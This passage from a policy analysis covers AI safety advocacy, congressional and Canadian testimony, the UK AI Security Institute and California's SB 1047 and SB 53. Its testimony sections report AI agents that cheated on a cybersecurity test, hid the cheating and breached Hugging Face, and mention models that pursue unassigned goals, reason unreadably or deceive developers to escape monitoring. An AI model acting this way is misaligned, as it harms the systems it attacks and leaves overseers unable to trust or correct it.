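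Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies and that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms.

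Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, select people for their views on long-term risk, or steer them to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

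Horizon's rules support part of Zwetsloot's answer. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and their host directs all their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). A senator who dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it. But a funder doesn't need to give orders if most of the people it pays already share its concerns. An overworked office also tends to rely on whoever understands the subject.

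Politico reported that fellows appeared to be helping to write AI bills, but it did not identify any clause that was there because of a fellow. The offices that replied said the fellows' work was closely supervised. One fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law, and another mainly on biotechnology. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, called the influence "covert", which goes too far because Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, though the funding was harder to trace.

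The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later found Horizon fellows in the offices of nine Republicans and six Democrats in Congress. One of the Republicans, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, which is close to what many effective altruists favour. His office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill. Politicians who worry about China's military want similar controls, so Banks may have needed no persuading. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic claims about AI.

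An office that hosts a fellow could answer Skaggs's complaint with little effort by disclosing the programme and its main donors whenever the fellow works on a bill. Colleagues could then judge the advice for themselves. Stretton's rule would go much further. It would bar AI fellows from working on AI if they are funded by any foundation with views on AI, and Congress would lose most of the help it has. Zwetsloot himself said that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists can't overpower them.

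### Joining a new agency

Britain went further and recruited the experts as government staff. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported 11 weeks later that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. They had come from DeepMind, Microsoft, and nonprofits and academic groups that work on AI risk, including Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

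Hogarth's next report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the team's combined experience at 150 years. That is a flattering measure, and later reports gave the number of staff instead. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 in May. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI.

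The taskforce could not match industry pay, but Hogarth's team wrote that "we can compete on mission" (quoted in Computer Weekly). According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars. It also helps that the institute has money for research. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026.

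The taskforce also took on Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. Secondment brings experts into government quickly and without a permanent move, but a nonprofit gives up a lot when it lends both its founders. Secondees also return to employers who may want something from the department, so conflict-of-interest rules matter. The taskforce applied the department's ordinary rules, along with the usual restrictions on the jobs people take after leaving.

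The taskforce's partners included METR (then called ARC Evals), Redwood Research and researchers at RAND. Such partnerships may give evaluators the best access available, because officials bring them a specific question.

Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI. The taskforce's hires and partners give that claim some support. But its advisory board also included intelligence and security officials and a family doctor, and one of its partners was a commercial cybersecurity firm.

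Experts who join the institute also give up some freedom. It cannot regulate companies, does not receive information about how they train their leading models, and keeps much of its research private. A researcher there who finds something alarming can tell a minister, which few campaigners can do, but cannot take it to a newspaper if the minister does nothing.

### How bluntly to speak

Experts and NGOs who get a meeting with an official must decide whether to mention human extinction. Before ControlAI began its campaign, the MPs and staffers who saw its draft statement all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

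García Martínez opens her conversations with parliamentarians by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction risk and handing over the list of people who signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. If she instead gave her own opinion that AI could wipe out humanity, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to defend an outlandish claim without any authority in the field. Some parliamentarians are surprised to find Bill Gates on the list. If they suspect the companies of exaggerating to attract investors, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to give similar warnings.

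A list of famous names works as an introduction, but it can also mislead, because other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, reject the warning. A parliamentarian who later learns this from a company lobbyist may feel misled. Including a sentence about the disagreement would prevent this.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends proposals that reduce serious AI risks while serving aims the government already has, because political interest in AI safety can fade quickly. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but by early 2025 the American vice president was telling the follow-up summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A country that prepares for AI-driven cyberattacks on its power grid, for example, also becomes better at spotting early signs of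 worse dangers. Whittlestone also supports efforts to persuade officials that the risks are serious, and opposes presenting safety policy under a false description, so the proposals must actually serve the government's other aims.

ControlAI's results show that backbenchers will sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Nobody tried a milder statement on a similar group, so it's unclear whether the word helps. The results also reveal little about ministers, whose signatures commit the government. ControlAI has had almost no recorded meetings with ministers, but neither have most nonprofits, so its bluntness may not be the reason.

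Whether to open a meeting with extinction risk should depend partly on the request. An official can support the reporting of serious AI incidents because of fraud or hacking alone, so a visitor who insists on discussing extinction first may lose an easy agreement. A group that wants a ban on superintelligence has to explain the extinction risk, because nobody will ban it over hacking. But hiding the main reason for even a modest proposal can weaken it. An official who thinks incident reporting is only about hacking may draft the rule so narrowly that companies don't have to report a model that resisted its operators' control.

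Critics from AI ethics raise a different concern, that lawmakers have limited attention for AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people feel they get "one shot" before Congress loses interest in a technical subject. If so, discussing extinction may leave less time for problems such as discriminatory software. Advocates who care about both can say so, and officials might be more willing to believe them about extinction once they have helped with more immediate problems.

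García Martínez and Whittlestone agree that advocates must not mislead the people they advise. An advocate can open a meeting with cyberattacks and still say, before it ends, that loss of control is the greater worry. This has become easier to say in Britain. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and by late 2026 the prime minister had read a similar warning aloud to MPs.

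## Testifying before legislatures

Testifying at a hearing puts an expert's words on the record, where rivals, journalists and later committees can check them, whereas a private meeting with a legislator leaves no public trace unless someone talks about it afterwards. Experts who testify also face questions from politicians who may be asking for reasons other than to get information.

### From invitation to transcript

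In the US Congress, outside witnesses testify only to committees. Staff look for suitable people and members suggest others, but the chair makes the final choice (Ban, Park and You, *How Are Politicians Informed?*, 2023). Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. An expert who wants to testify therefore needs to know majority or minority staff. In Canada, the parties usually give the committee's clerk lists of proposed witnesses.

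Committees can subpoena reluctant witnesses but often let them decline. Sam Altman declined to appear at a Senate hearing in September 2026, and the hearing went ahead without him.

The witness first sends a written statement, usually at least a day before the hearing. It can be long and full of references, and staff use it to prepare questions. Stuart Russell's statement for a Senate hearing in July 2023 included a short history of AI that described the mobile robots of the 1960s and a Mercedes that drove itself on the autobahn in 1987 (Russell, 2023). In the House, witnesses from outside government must also file a form declaring federal grants and money from foreign governments that relate to the subject. The form does not cover grants from philanthropists, which are the more likely source of conflicts of interest in AI safety.

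Each witness gets about five minutes to speak, enough for perhaps 750 words. Witnesses in House hearings averaged about 1,923 words, by Ban and colleagues' count, so more than half of a typical testimony probably comes in reply to questions. Each member has about five minutes for questions, and some use most of it to make a speech. A witness who begins a reply with background may run out of time before answering the question. In September 2026 a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied, then explained that researchers had already seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

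Members can send further written questions after the hearing, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. Witnesses may correct transcription errors and grammar but not the substance of what they said. A witness who got a fact wrong has to write to the committee separately, preferably before an opponent points out the error.

### Hearings to learn and hearings to display

Some committee chairs hold hearings to gather information. In early 2020, Senator Lamar Alexander's committee called four witnesses to explain how the new coronavirus might affect public health and the world economy. Alexander thought at the time that most Americans were at low risk, according to Ban, Park and You in *Hearings on the Hill*.

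Other politicians use hearings to display positions they already hold. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes an exchange in which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi pointed to a visual aid about an OpenAI scientist who had wanted to build a bunker. He then promoted his own bill, which would require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. A witness could still help by telling the committee that, as thezvi points out, nobody knows how to guarantee such alignment.

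Ban and colleagues collected 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witness appearances, and sorted the witnesses' employers into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses whose affiliation the researchers could identify. Companies and trade associations together made up 15 percent, think tanks and universities 8.5 percent, and nonprofits 7.5 percent. Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the late-1970s peak, so a place on a panel is harder to get.

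One study used whether a hearing concerned a particular bill as a measure of the committee's intentions. Committees invited more people from think tanks, universities and federal agencies when there was no bill. When they had a bill to promote or defend, they invited more trade associations, unions and membership groups, whose support or opposition affects its chances of passing. Technical experts are therefore most likely to be invited early, while the chair is still undecided.

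One study compared how much analysis different witnesses provide by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts from ten Congresses, beginning in 1997. Federal officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious groups used them least. Officials used only about 32 more of them per testimony than citizens did. Counting words can't show whether an analysis is right, because a witness can use analytical vocabulary to make a false claim.

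Committees also invite fewer federal officials and more outside researchers when one party controls Congress and the other the presidency. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 under a Republican president, so independent AI experts may get more invitations from 2027. But committees need staff who know whom to ask. After Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on in-house expertise called far fewer scientific and technical witnesses.

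### The Senate in 2023 and 2024

Altman drew the most attention when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy opened his questions with the hypothesis that many members of Congress did not understand AI (HYGO News, *3 Hypotheses From Kennedy*). Altman said the technology could go badly wrong and proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thought chatbots were unreliable, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. The evidence was mostly examples, such as a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment.

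In July the same subcommittee heard Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Amodei warned that within two or three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps for making biological weapons. He based this on six months of work with biosecurity specialists, but Anthropic kept the details private for safety reasons, so senators could not have the findings checked independently. In 2025 the company tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give novices such help. That fits Amodei's forecast, but it is also based on Anthropic's own assessment.

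None of the three July witnesses thought the danger was exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who thinks it is, testified to a different committee, Intelligence, that September and defended the open release of models. The two leaders of the Judiciary subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that month centred on a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

The subcommittee held another hearing on the subject in September 2024, with former insiders as witnesses. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board, described in her written testimony the gap between what people said inside the leading companies and what the public heard (Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI that matched people at most valuable work could arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of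 other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

The second claim was much better evidence than the forecast, because Saunders had worked at OpenAI and the company could have contradicted him. His old job put him in only a somewhat better position than other experts to make the forecast. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, broadened the panel's concerns beyond extinction. The witnesses called for whistleblower protection, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to provide it in 2025.

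### Canada

The Canadian Parliament held hearings on AI risk in 2025 and 2026 that gave campaigners unusual prominence. The witnesses included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, two people from ControlAI, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur turned campaigner, and the Montreal researcher David Krueger also testified. Andrea (2026), one of the ControlAI witnesses, writes that the group's work led to the hearings. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country.

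Everyone on that list has warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic, so their disagreements are mostly about remedies. Committee members would need someone else to explain the weak points of the argument.

Geoffrey Hinton testified before a Canadian Senate committee on 26 February 2026. The chair introduced him as the "Godfather of AI" (Senate of Canada, 2026). His session was part of a study that also covered data governance, privacy, ethics and the benefits of AI. Such studies normally end in a report with recommendations, which suits an early stage of policymaking. Canada was at that stage because its main AI bill had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

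### The private briefing of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, so senators had a real incident to ask about by September. Early that month an Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited colleagues to a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers for the one-hour session on 16 September as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach.

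Kennedy was the only Republican senator who came. Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody took an oath or kept a transcript, as HuffPost Greece notes in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. Journalists had to rely on what participants told them. Reports differ on where Hinton made his most quoted remark, that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* says he made it during the closed briefing, while HuffPost Greece says he made it to reporters afterwards. He also called the breach a "little Chernobyl" and said AI was already designing better AI.

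Later that day Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act without a normal vote. The bill would require a "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting. He worried about its effect on things like medical software and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

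A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The briefing did not produce the bill, because Sanders had announced it the day before he met the experts, at an event described in KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency legislation, arguing that it would make America lose the race with China.

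Private briefings have a longer history in the Senate. In July 2023, intelligence and defence officials gave senators their first classified briefing on AI. The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* reported that they were more worried afterwards but no closer to a plan. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, then held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates. Closed sessions let speakers discuss confidential information and let politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment.

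Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that Schumer's closed forums gave executives extraordinary access while nobody outside could assess their claims. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of AI bills at the time. Their first point is strong, but the second is doubtful because the public hearings of 2023 and 2024 did not lead to a federal law on frontier models either.

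### Senate and city hearings in autumn 2026

Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a public hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes five witnesses. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most detailed evidence. He said that of about 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity test, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

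Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described a more modest danger. He said AI made attacks on industrial equipment faster and easier, but did not necessarily create new kinds of attack. He gave the example of an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

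Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted Congress to consider strict liability for cases where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage whether or not it was careless. Hawley had already argued much the same, so legislators can favor a particular policy going into a hearing even when there is no bill.

The sharpest disagreement was among the senators, over China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that it would not match American restraint, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The case for a slowdown depended partly on whether China would show restraint, but none of the five witnesses was there as an expert on China. No legislation was imminent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*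 (2026) had reported the day before that Johnson promised "steady hands" and no bill.

Five days later, the New York City Council questioned company representatives under oath. Meta had agreed to come, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). SpaceXAI did not attend even after a subpoena.

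Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. None of the four companies would estimate the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said she did not know it, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was acceptable (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). The council was already considering bills on whistleblowers and a city-run kill switch, so its members could at least ask about specific rules.

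### One witness per side

A committee that wants to look fair may invite one witness who fears AI and one who does not. If 90 of 100 specialists held the first view, the panel would make the field look evenly divided. A panel drawn entirely from one side wrongly suggests that specialists all agree. In April 2026 Sanders livestreamed a discussion with two researchers based in North America and two from China, and all four agreed that Hinton's warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Viewers could easily have assumed the whole field agreed.

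The same people also appear repeatedly. Tegmark spoke at the April event, in Canada and at the September briefing. Krueger spoke at the April event and in Canada, and Hinton spoke in Canada and at the September briefing.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would be a good choice for a committee that wants a sceptic. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They argue that governments should build resilience instead of trying to stop superintelligence. A witness with this view could accept everything Painter said about Hugging Face, but the two would disagree about whether tighter security and limits on what agents can access would be enough.

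Sorting witnesses into two sides hides partial agreement between them. In 2023, for example, Gary Marcus was scornful of what chatbots could do but still wanted an agency to oversee them. Committee staff could instead ask each witness before the hearing which of their claims most specialists would accept and which are their own views, then compare the answers with surveys of expert opinion.

Committees also need witnesses who are not experts. Hickok and Rotenberg want senators to hear from workers, teachers, parents and people whom AI systems have harmed. These witnesses would probably score low on a count of analytical words, but they can report things that no evaluator has measured.

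### Sorting one witness's claims

Daniel Kokotajlo was the fifth witness at the September Senate hearing and published his five-minute talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). The table sorts the claims from a passage near the beginning of the talk and adds one of the two requests he made at the end.

| Claim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIs write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI | Established finding | The companies report much the same, though "almost all" depends on what they count |
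| The companies are starting to train AIs to do the whole research process | Established finding | They have announced this aim themselves |
| There is about a 50 percent chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 | Forecast | He calls it his personal guess |
| About a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face | Established finding | METR's figures are 1,200 on the message board and 700 in the attack |
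| Companies that automate research will have swarms hundreds of times larger | Forecast | It depends on their computing power and how they choose to use it |
| Today's AIs sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, and hide it | Contested finding | Researchers have documented the behaviour but dispute whether "goals" is the right word |
| The agents knew they were exceeding their task | Contested finding | Their efforts at concealment support this, but "knew" is an interpretation |
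| If this happens again with far more capable AIs, people may not notice until too late | Forecast | He introduces it with "I fear" |
| The companies should spend perhaps 10 percent of their computing power on AI research, instead of about half | Policy preference | It rests on estimates of present spending and a judgement about acceptable risk |

Unlike many witnesses, Kokotajlo clearly marks his forecasts. His contested claims are easier to miss because he states them as flatly as the facts around them. He could have avoided this by saying, as Painter did, that the agents tried to disguise how they had completed their tasks, which is just as alarming and doesn't require deciding what an AI system knows.

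In his request, he also predicts that the cut would significantly slow the race to automate research. A senator who shares his fears could still doubt this, because the companies might find ways to do the same research with less computing power.

Vivid phrases in testimony tend to outlast careful ones. Kokotajlo told the Senate that companies might think they had solved a safety problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), which covered Kokotajlo's appearance in New York, used the same image in its headline.

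### Common errors

Witnesses often answer questions outside their field because a politician has asked them in public. When New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked how to weigh safety against competition with China, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner replied that misaligned AI could become an adversary more powerful than China. Turner is qualified to explain how a system might become misaligned, but the comparison also requires expertise on China. A witness can say so without weakening their testimony.

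Interests that come out later do more damage than those a witness declares. Altman told Kennedy in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but in late 2024 he told an interviewer that he had a tiny stake through an old investment fund. The amount was trivial, but critics could say that he had misled a senator. Safety advocates face similar suspicion. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks publicly questioned whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits, and an industry ally called the wider campaign "naked political activism", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Kokotajlo told senators why he had resigned from OpenAI, but in his five minutes he did not say who funds his nonprofit or whether he still has OpenAI shares, which would have taken only a sentence each.

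Another error is to give a probability without a basis. In April Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at "a lot higher than 20%". Coxon's estimate of "more likely than not" assumed the current path but gave no date. A witness who offers a number should specify the event, the period it covers, and whether the number comes from a model, a survey or personal judgement. Dwyer refused to give a number, which was no better, since a company that calls every level of risk unacceptable should explain why it continues.

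Many witnesses alarm a committee without asking for anything it can do. After Sanders's briefing, Hinton told reporters that "we need to slow down", which gives a legislator's staff nothing to draft. Ohm proposed a legal standard and named the kinds of damage it should cover, so staff could have started drafting a clause.

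## Turning proposals into law

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill that a legislator introduces. The sponsor proposes the idea, usually helps to write the text and then lobbies for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, the state's 2024 bill on frontier AI. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a youth campaign that Sneha Revanur founded when she was 15. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Wiener also introduced and two of the same groups sponsored.

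### What SB 1047 would have done

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a company had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before using or releasing the model, it had to test for "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them, or comparably grave harm. The company could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

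The bill also required yearly independent audits and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of any safety incident. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

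Wiener had already softened the bill by then. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analysed a version that would have created a state office to accredit auditors and collect safety certificates, and required companies to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and Wiener accepted several. He removed the office and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar and less demanding legal standard. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that such rules should come from Congress.

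The changes did not reduce opposition among legislators. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 and the final one by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The case against SB 1047

Opponents included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, many venture capitalists and some prominent academics, such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. They argued that the bill would be expensive, that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and that its requirements were unclear.

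The Assembly committee responded to objections about cost by saying that the bill affected only models with $100 million training runs, and that the tests resembled what the companies already claimed to do. A company that spends that much on one model can afford an auditor. The opponents' argument about indirect costs was stronger. Startups and universities build on models that large companies release for free. If Meta kept its best models to itself because of the legal risk, these users would lose access, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

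The argument about open models was even stronger. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and retrain it. The company that published the weights can't monitor or recall the copies. The committee pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies a company controlled, so nobody had to build a remote kill switch into an open model. However, the June version kept the original company responsible for a modified copy unless someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training.

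The committee supported the bill but doubted that a company could guarantee so much. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 new examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. From these numbers, the committee estimated that retraining one 65-millionth the size of the original training could alter the model. The bill's defenders could reply that a company should not give away a model that it can't make safe to give away. That is a good answer for a model that clearly helps people make a biological weapon, but a weaker one for a model whose dangers nobody can measure yet.

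Critics complained that phrases in the bill such as "unreasonable risk" and "materially enable" were vague. Courts have applied a standard of reasonable care to other industries for more than a century, and the bill required them to compare a company's safety plan with those of its competitors. Still, no court had applied the standard to a frontier model, so a company might not learn what it meant until someone sued.

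A late amendment made this worse. Wiener wanted to exempt people who spent less than $10 million modifying a model, but the final definition of a modified copy, read literally, left out these cheaper modifications altogether. Lawyers could have argued either way about whether the original company was responsible for them, and they were the changes the committee had worried about. The opponents were right that companies could not have been sure in advance whether they complied, although a broad duty does cover dangers that nobody has thought to list, whereas a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date.

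Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. A small model can do damage in a sensitive setting, and a large one may do only harmless work. This is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold, especially as small models improve, but it doesn't apply well to the bill's main targets, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whatever its maker intended it for.

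### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help California write better rules. Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of incidents and independent assessment of models, but did not endorse any bill.

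Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrow bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure requirements that followed the report.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Required, with a redacted public copy | Required and published, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **Dangerous models** | No use or release at unreasonable risk | No such ban |
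| **Shutdown** | Company must be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| **Use inside the company** | Risk assessment before any use beyond training and testing | Regular summaries of the risks for state officials |
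| **Largest penalty** | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The sponsors had wanted safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection since 2024. The governor's own experts then recommended much the same, so he could sign the new bill without reversing himself. It left out the release ban and the liability attached to it, both of which industry had fought. The sponsors and the working group both supported independent audits, which the July draft would have required from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

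Encode says it got the law to cover models that companies use only internally. Revanur says this was possible because well-informed safety advocates took part in the negotiations. The provision matters because companies often run their most capable models for months before the public sees them, and use them to build the next ones. SB 1047 had already included a requirement to assess a model before using it for anything other than training or testing, so Encode saved part of that earlier provision in a milder form. State officials now get regular summaries of the risks, but the public does not see them.

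SB 53 also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under SB 1047, a model that acted without a user's request could trigger a report if this raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the loss-of-control clause did not apply. The state would then have to rely on the deception clause.

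Revanur concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She sees the law's main value in giving a large state the staff and experience to act quickly if Congress doesn't. That is plausible, but the opponents' fears about cost haven't really been tested, because SB 53 requires so much less than SB 1047 did.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk on the restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

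Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Those were legitimate questions in the lawsuit, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to the restructuring.

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, and refused to hand over the documents. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to get insurance. Revanur recalls that Encode's staff worried that their conversations with legislators would become public. She denounced the tactic but kept her response restrained, because Encode would have to negotiate with OpenAI's lobbyists in state after state. A small group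 that takes on a large company should budget for a lawyer and assume that the company may one day read its messages to legislators.

### Copying a text that has already passed

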